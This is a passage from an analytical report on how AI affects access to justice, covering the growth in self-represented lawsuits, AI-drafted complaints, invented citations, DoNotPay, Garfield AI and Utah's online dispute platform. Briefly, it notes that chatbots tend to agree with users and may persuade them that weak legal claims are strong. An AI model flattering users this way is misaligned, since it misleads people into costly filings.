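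The model assumes that people judge their chances correctly. If the first worker's claim is worth $500 but the chatbot makes it look like $3,000, the worker files and ends up worse off. The model also leaves out what the defendant and the court spend on the case.

In Vermont, people representing themselves filed 1,121 federal cases in fiscal 2024, up from about 45 a year. In nearly all the new cases, applicants asked a judge to order US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles green card applications, to decide an application it had delayed. Applicants had shared instructions online. The writer of one popular guide had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a draft, then paid a lawyer $150 through a freelance website to review it. Most of these people probably had good reason to complain, since some applicants had waited two years or more, and AI made it cheap to take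 their complaints to court.

According to the model, AI should matter most in types of cases where many people were already close to going without a lawyer. To test this, Shah and Levy divided 86 case types into "simple" and "complex" by how common self-representation was before AI. The simple group includes civil rights cases (51% self-represented) and foreclosures (31%), and the complex group includes insurance (5%) and patents (3%). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one.

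Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because a 50% increase adds 15 percentage points to a share of 30% but only 2 to a share of 4%. Shah and Levy's figures for court activity imply that the number of self-represented cases had grown by roughly 90% in the simple group and 80% in the complex group by mid-2025, though the Vermont cases may inflate the figure for the complex group. AI may therefore have spread self-representation more widely than the shares suggest.

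### Whether AI caused the rise

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time and there is no comparison group without it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other explanations, such as debt. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who cannot pay their credit card bills get sued, and they cannot afford lawyers.

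But the growth is among plaintiffs, not people who get sued. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in fiscal 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Borrowers also sometimes sue their lenders over debt, and AI can make these suits easier to bring. Lawyers for mortgage companies described a wave of such suits to Lee (2026) in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*. In *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders*, Briggett uses a Mississippi case to warn lenders that borrowers with AI can complicate and prolong loan enforcement.

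Georgetown Law also says that self-representation rose from 10% to 14% of the federal caseload between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, whereas Shah and Levy describe it as stable in those years. Even by Georgetown Law's figures, the recent rise was faster, at 5.4 percentage points in two years compared with four points in four years.

Another part of the argument is that complex cases involve richer people, such as patent holders, who can afford lawyers through a downturn. But the complex group also includes disputes over Social Security disability benefits, and few of those claimants are rich. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points. Hardship alone should have raised it, unless lawyers would take these cases for a portion of the benefits.

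Georgetown Law's point about federal enforcement is stronger. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. People those agencies might have helped may have sued on their own. That could explain some of the increase in 2025, when self-represented cases grew by about 10,000, more than twice the previous year's increase. It cannot explain the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, four months before the administration took office.

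An increase in immigration arrests may also have contributed. The case types Shah and Levy studied include petitions from immigration detainees, most of whom had no lawyer even before AI. But arrests would not explain why the self-represented share also rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases.

### Looking for AI in the text

Shah and Levy also ran 200 federal complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

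Georgetown Law objects that Pangram is a black box, that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text, and that detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI. The complaints from before 2023 partly answer these objections, because they are legal texts that AI almost certainly did not write, and the detector wrongly flagged only one. They are weaker evidence about non-native speakers without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents in the public archive from which the sample was drawn.

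The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote, although Georgetown Law describes it as self-represented litigants' filings. The 18% therefore probably understates the share of people without lawyers who use AI. The main finding, the growth in filings, does not depend on the detector.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) supports Georgetown Law's general concern about detectors. Depending on its settings, a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of one set of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, as written by AI. To calibrate their detectors, the Stanford researchers collected court documents with invented citations, which are near-certain evidence of AI use. They then estimated how many new complaints were closer to those documents than to complaints from before ChatGPT.

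By this method, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. It was also above a third in San Francisco, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Among self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026). These figures suggest that most people who now start an ordinary lawsuit without a lawyer in Santa Clara use AI to write it. They don't show whether debtors use AI to respond, because they exclude debt collection cases and cover only complaints, not defendants' answers.

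The evidence from Britain is much thinner. AI Directory relays, without figures, a Financial Times report that some lawyers see a surge of long, very detailed employment tribunal claims, which can be hard to sort through and may misuse the law.

AI is the most likely main cause of the federal increase, given the timing, the growth among plaintiffs and the spread of AI text. Weaker enforcement in 2025 probably contributed too. No one knows how many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have stayed out of court and how many would have hired a lawyer.

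### How the cases turn out

For self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy compared outcomes before and after AI became widely available.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of the cases has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law thinks they overlooked an improvement in their data, since people without lawyers now lose less often and settle more often. But dismissals, which also usually leave a plaintiff with nothing, have risen and partly offset the fall in losses. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%, and the improvement came entirely from settlements.

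The settlement rate has changed only slightly, but because there are now many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. At least some of the people who settled must have received something they would not have got without suing, though the records do not show how much.

Some defendants may have paid just to end the case. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), a lawyer who defends employers said these cases can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. Higher costs give a defendant a reason to offer more, whether the claim is strong or weak. This gives a person with a single case some of the bargaining power that repeat players usually have.

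Cohen-Sasson examined whether complaints written with AI do better than others, using 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed between fiscal 2018 and 2025. All were in civil rights cases or cases under certain other federal statutes. The main analysis covered complaints written freely rather than on a court form, because AI text is harder to spot on a form.

Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, many words that are common in chatbot output, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if its average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also passed this threshold, so the increase of 13.9 percentage points is a better measure than the total share flagged. The flagging rate closely followed the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weak support because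 any two things that rise steadily will move together. The three features also began to appear together in the same complaints much more often, which is more persuasive.

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%).

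The study found no detectable difference in win rates, but it had few wins to compare. Only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, and plaintiffs won three of them (6.4%). In the comparison group, plaintiffs won 28 of 333 (8.4%). The true rate for flagged cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, so AI could have doubled or halved these plaintiffs' chances without the study detecting it. The comparison also leaves out settlements, which are far more common than wins.

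The higher dismissal rate is based on many more cases, 406 flagged and 1,911 others. It is consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes changed little overall, because if about one case in six is flagged, a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher among flagged cases raises the overall rate by only 1.3 points.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. Since two Supreme Court rulings in 2007 and 2009, federal complaints have had to state facts that make the claim plausible. More citations do not make up for facts that a person left out when describing the problem to a chatbot. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a poor claim is a good one.

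The gap in dismissals may also partly reflect a difference between careless and careful use of AI. The method detects AI text that a person left mostly unchanged, so someone who used a chatbot to understand the law and then wrote the complaint in their own words would probably end up in the comparison group.

### Who gains

So far, AI seems to have helped mostly people who want to sue. If chatbots were also leading many people to answer a claim instead of ignoring it, the number of cases with a self-represented defendant should have risen. In federal court it fell by about 8%, even counting cases in which neither side had a lawyer, which became more common. Businesses may have sued fewer individuals there, however, and we can infer little from federal figures about the much larger number of debtors and tenants in state courts.

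The new plaintiffs also don't seem to be the poorest people with legal problems. Filing a civil case in federal court costs $405, and people who can't afford the fee can ask the court to waive it. The share of self-represented filings with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Among complaints filed since then, the flagged ones were about as likely as the others to have a waiver.

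The number of poor people filing in federal court seems to have risen, even though their share of cases fell. Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 4,152 cases a quarter from self-represented plaintiffs before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards. If the fee waiver rates apply to these cases, filings with a waiver rose by roughly 30%, from about 1,760 a quarter to 2,310, while filings without one rose by about 70%. Filings with a waiver would then account for only about a quarter of the growth. Many of the other plaintiffs may still be unable to afford a lawyer, since someone who can pay $405 to file may not have $15,000 for a lawyer.

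Many of the new plaintiffs seem to be one-shotters. In 79.4% of the flagged complaints, the main plaintiff's name had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints. Some of these people may have sued in state court or in another kind of case, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that AI mostly helps a few habitual litigants file more.

### Invented citations and sanctions

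Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and a person without legal training may not know how to check them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors. When Bloomberg Law published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the database held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from 2025. Lawyers, prosecutors and even judges have also cited invented cases.

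Fines over AI use are rare for people without lawyers but are becoming more common. According to Strom, American courts ordered at least 24 self-represented litigants to pay money over their use of AI between the second half of 2023 and March 2026, more than half of them since December 2025. By comparison, self-represented plaintiffs brought about 39,000 federal cases in fiscal 2025 alone.

The largest penalty, more than $66,000 in the other side's legal fees, went to a man who had sued over the right to register internet addresses such as "a.com". He had repeatedly cited cases that did not exist, even after apologising, and the judge found that he was litigating in bad faith. The defendants' lawyers had asked for more than $210,000 for checking his citations and answering his filings. Charlotin told Strom that invented citations are often only one factor in a sanction, and that many of the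 people sanctioned are habitual litigants. An ordinary person who makes one honest mistake probably faces a much smaller risk.

Courts differ in how they treat self-represented people who file AI-written text. New York's rules on signing court documents apply to everyone. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), where a judge there adopts a new model rule on AI, a self-represented person must review and certify AI text just as a lawyer must, and risks the same sanctions. The paper found no research on whether people without legal training can judge the quality of such text. Scott Varholak, Colorado's chief federal magistrate judge, has not sanctioned anyone for invented citations and finds it hard to punish self-represented people for them because they lack lawyers' research tools.

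People without lawyers therefore find it harder to meet the same duty to check citations. A lawyer can run a draft through a commercial citation checker in minutes, while someone relying on a free chatbot might ask the same chatbot whether its cases are real. A free public tool for checking citations would help these people more than the threat of a fine, and would also save judges work.

### What a longer queue costs

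More filings mean more work for courts. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items in a court's record of a case, such as motions, responses and orders. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. This was partly because there were more cases and partly because the average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 per case to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI as well.

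Opponents also have more to read. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert (2026) describes working at a Minneapolis defence firm in the summer of 2025. Many filings looked professional enough to need a full response but contained so many legal errors that answering them took a long time. The firm had to address every claim and check every citation. An insurer can spread the cost of responding over thousands of cases, but a small landlord or a former business partner may be no richer than the person suing.

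So far the extra work has not visibly slowed the federal courts. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. This may not last. Congress sets the number of federal judges and last increased it substantially in 1990.

Queues also tend to lengthen suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. If a judge is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the length of an average case. If the work grows by an eighth, the judge is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to nine times that length. Real courts are more flexible, because judges can work longer hours or spend less time on each case. If they spend less time, cases will end as quickly as before but people will get less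 of a hearing, and Shah and Levy's data on duration would not show the difference.

The federal court in Colorado may be close to this point. Varholak expects about 7,000 civil cases in 2026, twice the usual number, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). His own caseload has grown from 252 cases in 2016, when he joined the court, to 534. He blames both AI-assisted filings, which tend to be longer and to include objections to routine rulings, and petitions from people in immigration detention. About 100 of these petitions arrive each week.

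At that rate, the detention petitions alone would total 5,200 in a full year, more than the whole expected increase. AI is therefore probably not the main reason for the number of new cases in Colorado, though it may add a lot of work to each one.

The court has tried to speed up the most urgent cases by moving the detention petitions from magistrate judges to district judges. Magistrate judges can decide the petitions only if the parties consent, and getting consent caused delay. They now do much of the district judges' other work instead. A detainee may get a quick decision, but someone with an ordinary claim for lost wages has no such priority. A person in an emergency can ask for a temporary order, but has to know that such orders exist and how to justify one.

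Delay affects the two sides differently. An employer who owes money usually benefits from keeping it for another year, while a worker who has lost a job may accept a poor settlement to pay the rent. If AI brings thousands more people into court and the number of judges stays the same, some of what the new plaintiffs gain will come from making other people wait longer, including those with stronger or more urgent claims.

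Something similar could happen outside the courts. If USCIS processes the Vermont plaintiffs' applications first without adding staff, applicants who have not sued will wait longer for a decision.

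## Automated legal services: price, quality and who may sell them

Some companies sell AI as a legal service in its own right. DoNotPay sold Americans a subscription to what it called a robot lawyer, until regulators objected to its claims. Garfield AI is a regulated law firm that recovers small debts in England and Wales. Both charged far less than a lawyer would. They differed mainly in who checked the work and who was responsible if it went wrong.

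### What DoNotPay sold

DoNotPay's subscription, which at times cost $36 every two months, covered services from passport photos to small claims lawsuits. Its advertisements said that users could sue anyone at the press of a button. According to the *Complaint* issued by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the company promised "ironclad" letters tailored to each case. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that compared its robot lawyer favourably with human ones. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

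The FTC alleged that the service asked for very few facts. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase describing it. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the person typed. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly. General chatbots often fail to ask for missing facts too, but they do use the facts a person gives them.

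DoNotPay's employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of its legal features produced, and the company had not hired lawyers to test them. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC said the tool did not do this.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 subscribers would pay in a year at $36 every two months. It also had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people.

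The order restricts what DoNotPay says about its products but sets no standard for the products. The State Bar of California had gone further in June 2023, alleging that the service itself amounted to practising law without a licence. DoNotPay replied that it had taken the products that generated legal documents off its website. Some subscribers had complained that their documents were unfit for use, but the FTC gave no figures on how their disputes ended, so its case is much better evidence about the company's promises than about what happened to the people who relied on them.

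### How Garfield AI works

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, built it to recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

Young describes the process in *Introducing Garfield AI*, an episode of the firm's own podcast, Litigating AI. The user uploads an unpaid invoice and any written contract. The software checks that the claim is a valid small debt and not too old, and calculates the interest due. The user can then pay £2 to send a polite reminder, or £7.50 to send the formal letter that should come before a claim. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield drafts the court papers and files them once the user approves.

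If the debtor does not answer the claim, Garfield helps the user apply for a default judgment. If the debtor admits the debt but wants more time, it helps the user decide how to respond. If the debtor defends the claim, it prepares the case up to the hearing.

Debt claims suit this kind of software because the court prescribes the steps and the creditor usually has the most important facts on an invoice. A tenant defending an eviction has no equivalent document to upload and may not know which facts matter.

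The SRA wanted safeguards before it approved the firm. The client must approve every step, and the system cannot suggest case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance. A client harmed by a serious mistake can therefore hold someone responsible, which a person using a general chatbot usually cannot do.

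It is less clear how much a solicitor reads. At launch Young was checking every document himself, which the Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the service became popular. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, he planned to move to checking a sample chosen by risk, and the team included four solicitors and a barrister. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025), however, found Young was the only solicitor on the SRA's listing for the firm. A £7.50 fee does not buy much of a solicitor's time in any case. Young says the firm tracks the quality of its output, but the results it publicises are sums of money recovered.

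### The Wandsworth case

In June 2026 a Garfield client, a freelance human resources consultant, won a contested trial at Wandsworth County Court in London against a hospitality business that had not paid her. The court awarded her the full £7,000 and dismissed the business's counterclaim. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, she used Garfield for all the legal work before trial, including the particulars of claim, the response to the counterclaim and four witness statements.

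She decided not to represent herself at the hearing, so Garfield instructed a barrister, Dominic Li. The other side also had a barrister. The outcome depended on whether the two sides had made an oral agreement and what its terms were. Li said the preparation had helped, but that arguing the case remained "a fundamentally human exercise".

Sellers (2026), in *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, gives the claimant's total legal bill as about £400, but that was only Garfield's charge. The Lawyer Portal (2026) lists a court fee of £455 and a hearing fee of £345 for a claim of this size, which brings the cost to about £1,200 before the barrister's fee. A winning claimant can usually recover the court fees from the defendant but has to pay them first. Even so, she saved a good deal, since a solicitor would typically charge around £2,500 just to draft the claim documents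 in a disputed case.

Young says that she could not have afforded lawyers and that there would have been no case without Garfield. The judgment is unpublished, and a firm has good reason to publicise a win. But the case shows that AI-drafted papers can hold up when an opponent's lawyers examine them and a judge hears the evidence, whereas DoNotPay's letters had no comparable test.

### Who the customers are

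Garfield acts only for claimants, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). Some of them are one-shotters like the consultant, or small traders like Young's brother-in-law, a plumber whose unpaid invoices inspired the product. A cheap way to sue can correct an imbalance for them, because a large customer can otherwise delay payment knowing that the supplier won't sue.

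Other customers are large companies with their own finance departments. In 2025 about two-fifths of users were lawyers, and most of the law firms were using the service to collect on their own unpaid bills, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. Private doctors were using it to pursue patients whose insurance had not covered the full cost of treatment. Young planned to extend it to loans and to debts between landlords and tenants, where the person being sued is much more likely to be poor.

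The product increasingly suits customers who are owed many debts. Finance teams can use it to create claims in bulk, according to the firm's listing in the app store of Xero, an accounting software company (*Garfield*, 2026). The listing has a perfect rating from three reviews, one of them posted under Young's name. Some businesses now send every debt to Garfield once it has been overdue for a set time, and others are working back through six years of old invoices. A freelancer may gain more from a single claim, but a company can set up the system once and use it for every customer who pays late.

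A letter is often enough to recover a debt. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* reports that a transport consultancy recovered about £7,000 with one £7.50 letter. If the money was owed, this was a cheap and quick result for everyone. But such a cheap letter can also be worth sending when the debt is doubtful, and some people will pay without checking whether they owe the money.

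Garfield also tries to keep its fees at or below the amounts that the court lets a successful claimant recover, so a debtor who loses pays for most of the software used against them. Young argues that defendants benefit as well, because they receive properly presented claims. A clear claim is easier to answer, but the defendant still has to know how. A similar tool for defendants would be harder to fund, because a defendant who wins usually receives no money to pay for it.

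So far Garfield is too small to have changed much. Users started more than 600 claims in just over a year and recovered or resolved about £500,000. The county courts of England and Wales received nearly a thousand times as many claims in a single quarter of 2026.

### Who may give legal advice

England reserves some legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, but lets almost anyone give legal advice. American states are much stricter. As Escher and colleagues explain, someone without a licence may generally give legal information but may not apply the law to a particular person's situation. For example, they may say that tenants can ask for repairs, but not tell a tenant that the state of her ceiling gives her a defence. Breaking these rules against the unauthorised practice of law can lead to a fine or prison.

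Supporters say the rules protect people who cannot judge the quality of legal advice themselves. Lawyers have to pass exams, keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and clients can sue them for malpractice. Someone misled by an unlicensed adviser has fewer remedies, and some mistakes are permanent. Immigrants have missed deadlines and been deported after relying on bad advice from non-lawyers.

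Critics reply that the rules mostly protect lawyers from competition and leave poor people with no advice. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers file more of the complaints that lead to enforcement than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year. But officials might see few injuries because the rules work, or because victims never discover what went wrong.

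It is unclear how the rules on practising law apply to software. In 1999 a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, was practising law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. In a current case, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

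The plaintiff in that case is an insurance company that had to deal with the filings, not a consumer who got bad advice. A rule meant to protect people without lawyers can therefore also let a repeat player cut off its opponents' help. The repeat player's own use of AI is much safer from such a challenge, because licensed lawyers can sign whatever the software drafts.

Legal uncertainty also affects free services. LawHelp Interactive, an American service that uses older software to turn people's answers into legal documents, has delivered more than a million free sets of documents a year. Lauritsen and Westermann's *In With the Old* (2025) proposes adding a chatbot to help people write the narrative parts, such as why they need protection from a violent partner. It warns that opponents could attack this as unlicensed practice of law.

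They also ran a small experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. Given five incomplete letters from tenants about a problem in the home, GPT-4o asked for all the missing information and produced a complete letter each time. But it got only one of five employment contracts right when they had to follow a fixed template. Combining the two kinds of software might therefore work better than using either alone. The chatbot could help people tell their story, and the older program could fill in the form.

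### Upsolve and Utah

The clearest test of the American rules involves human volunteers. Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train non-lawyers, including a pastor, to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. They would help people fill in the state's one-page answer form, which is mostly tick-boxes. So many debt cases end by default, because the defendant never responds, that even this modest help could matter.

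In 2022 a federal judge temporarily stopped New York from enforcing its rules against the programme, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Preliminarily Enjoins New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*. An appeal court overturned that order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restricted speech, but held that they did so regardless of what was said, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*. The state therefore had to meet only the middle of three constitutional tests, which roughly requires rules to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary.

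Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. He found that the state has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical help, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed, and outside groups were still filing briefs in June 2026. In its *Amicus Brief* supporting Upsolve, the Manhattan Institute calls it an important question whether the state must produce evidence that this advice harms anyone.

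Advocates for poor people are on both sides of the Upsolve case. In the earlier appeal, civil legal aid organisations and consumer law experts backed the state, while the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice backed Upsolve. They disagree partly about what would follow from a win for Upsolve. A volunteer helping someone tick boxes on a form seems unlikely to do much harm, but a broad right to give legal advice could also protect future companies like DoNotPay.

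In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox to collect evidence before deciding who may sell legal services. In this supervised trial, approved businesses can offer legal services in ways the ordinary rules forbid, such as through software or trained nonlawyers. The court first planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years, until August 2027. It later tightened the entry requirements, and the number of participants fell sharply.

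Participants have to report complaints, and the regulator has recorded few relative to the number of services provided. This is mildly reassuring, particularly about fraud and obviously poor work. But people can complain only about mistakes they notice. A debtor whose adviser overlooked a good defence will probably conclude that the case was hopeless. To find such harm, the regulator would need to have lawyers review a random sample of the advice, or compare clients' results with those of similar people who got no help.

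### Two tiers of legal help

Legal scholar Drew Simshaw warned in *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022) that AI could produce a two-tier legal system in several ways. People with money might keep their lawyers, who would work better with AI, while poor people got only AI. Expensive law firms might be the only ones able to use legal AI well. Or AI might change little, and many people would still get no help. Simshaw concluded that regulators should deal with the obstacles to building good tools for poor people, not that poor people should go without AI.

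A commentary on Mondaq raises a similar concern about Garfield, that people on low incomes may get cheap standard products while wealthier clients keep personal advice. This concern applies much more to a tenant using a chatbot than to Garfield's current customers, since many of them are businesses and the person with the least help may be the debtor they are pursuing.

The usual reply to the objection that automated legal services create a two-tier system is that most of their users would not otherwise have a lawyer. American legal aid programmes turn away about half of eligible applicants, and a lawyer's better service does not help people who cannot get one. Banning automated services would take the cheaper option away from people who cannot afford a lawyer, without changing anything for those who can.

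This argument is strong when the help is sound and the person has no opponent, as when someone writes a simple will. In a lawsuit, the help must also be better than none, which the Arizona eviction website apparently was not for some tenants, and it must improve the person's position more than AI improves the opponent's. A debtor with a chatbot may write a better answer than before and still fall further behind a creditor whose lawyers can now prepare each case in minutes.

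The Wandsworth case suggests a way to make the tiers less separate. The consultant used AI for months of paperwork and paid a person for the three hours when she most needed one. Legal aid organisations could likewise leave routine drafting to software and send their few lawyers to hearings. But if governments treat AI as a reason to fund fewer lawyers, some people who would have had a lawyer will get a chatbot instead, and the usual reply does not apply to them.

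## Online dispute resolution: who takes part and who defaults

DoNotPay and Garfield offered help with court procedures that assume the parties have lawyers. Some courts have tried to change the procedures so that a person can deal with a small case on a phone, without a lawyer or a day off work. In online dispute resolution (ODR), the parties handle a dispute on a web platform, from the first filing through negotiation to a decision. People using American court platforms generally try to settle there first and return to the ordinary court process if they can't, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Online Dispute Resolution Evaluation and Performance Measurement Framework*.

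Online shopping encouraged courts to try online dispute resolution. Retailers settle more than 60 million disputes a year online, 90% of them without a mediator or judge, according to the National Center for State Courts' *NCSC’s evaluation shows potential for Utah’s ODR project* (2020). The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* predicted that if people could reach a court at any hour, fewer would fail to appear and lose by default. But courts have to bring in defendants who may first learn of the platform from legal papers, whereas eBay buyers and sellers already have accounts and want to use the site.

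### A debt case on Utah's platform

Utah's courts launched their own platform in September 2018, mainly for lawsuits over unpaid payday loans (small loans at very high interest). Fewer than 20 lenders filed the vast majority of the eligible debt cases. In *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), the Utah Supreme Court put every small claim in the pilot courts on the platform and predicted that more people would take part. The state now lists 48 courts that use it.

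After filing a claim, the lender has seven days to log in and must have someone deliver the papers to the borrower. Some cases stall at this stage. By early April 2019, courts had proof of delivery in 573 of the first 1,021 cases, according to Law360's *Utah's Online Dispute Platform Is Streamlining Small Claims* (2019), though some of the others were probably too recent to have it. The borrower then has 14 days from delivery to register. If the borrower doesn't, the lender can ask for a default judgment for the full amount.

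*The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of how borrowers would cope with the system. The researchers recruited eight people in the Tucson area of Arizona with backgrounds similar to those of people with personal loans. Each received sample court papers and worked through a mock case on their own phone, thinking aloud, while researchers played the lender and the court's facilitator. The web address on the papers was so long that none of the four people in a practice run could type it, so the researchers replaced it with a shorter one.

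In *Usability Evaluation of Utah's ODR Platform Provides Insights for Developing Accessible Tools* (Shack, 2020), three of the eight participants did not understand from the court papers that they could register, and only one could identify all the available options. Six were confused or worried about the amount claimed and how the lender had calculated the interest. On the registration page, people mistyped their names or case numbers, and some did not know whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. Registration took nearly nine minutes on average. Utah Courts' current instructions, *Small Claims*, still tell defendants to type their name exactly as it appears on the summons, even if it is misspelled.

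Participants did best at the negotiation. They could use the chat and agree a payment plan, although they wanted to know more about the facilitator's role. They struggled again when they had to upload a document or sign the agreement.

The researchers redesigned the papers and the platform with help from low-income residents, then tested the new version on eight more people. The table shows how many completed each step without help.

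| Step | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Get from the papers to the website | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Register and log in | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Share a document | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Review and sign the agreement | 2 of 7 | 8 of 8 |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Because of the pandemic, the second group came from the researchers' own households. Its members also used a clickable mock-up, which avoided the technical faults of the real system. On the real platform, the facilitator would have given some technical help, which the researchers deliberately withheld. Still, most of the original failures had simple causes, and better forms could prevent many of them.

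In real cases, 36% of defendants logged in, and about half of the cases that both sides joined ended in a settlement or a voluntary dismissal. So of every 100 defendants, roughly 18 resolved the case on the platform, 18 joined without resolving it and 64 never joined. Only 23 people in the whole pilot formally opted out, and nobody knows how many of the others who never joined tried to register and failed.

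Distrust may have kept some people away. In the design workshops, low-income participants doubted whether the papers and the website were genuine, and asked for a more visible state seal. They had reason to be careful. Utah's courts now warn of scam text messages impersonating them and demanding payment through links or QR codes, and the courts' own summons has also carried a QR code since 2022.

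### Whether defaults rose or fell

Samantha Thompson, a Utah borrower who fell behind on a payday loan in 2021, received a summons with no hearing date. The instruction to register on the online platform was in the middle of the third of five pages, followed by a 55-character web address, and the next page gave a different address. She missed the instruction, and four weeks later she owed $671 for the loan and interest plus $324 in costs, and the lender could take the money from her wages. She had not encountered the platform before, while the lender, Action Rent to Own, had already filed 363 cases there.

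Thompson's story comes from The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), an investigation that also compared default rates in two courts before and after they began using the platform.

| Court and plaintiff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| West Valley City, all plaintiffs | 43% | 59% |
| West Valley City, businesses | 46% | 62% |
| West Valley City, individuals | about 20% | about 20% |
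| Orem, all plaintiffs | 51% | 46% |
| Orem, Red Rock Financial (a payday lender) | 72% | 62% |

If West Valley City's default rate had been 43%, it would have had 603 fewer default judgments over nearly two and a half years. Five payday lenders filed 83% of the cases there.

These figures do not prove that the platform caused the rise, because the investigation had no comparison court that stayed offline and the pandemic covered about the last ten months of the data. In Orem, where the platform imposed the same penalty for not registering, defaults fell slightly. The evidence from Orem is weaker, because it covers only a year and a half and lacks data for the year before the platform started, but it suggests that going online does not always increase defaults.

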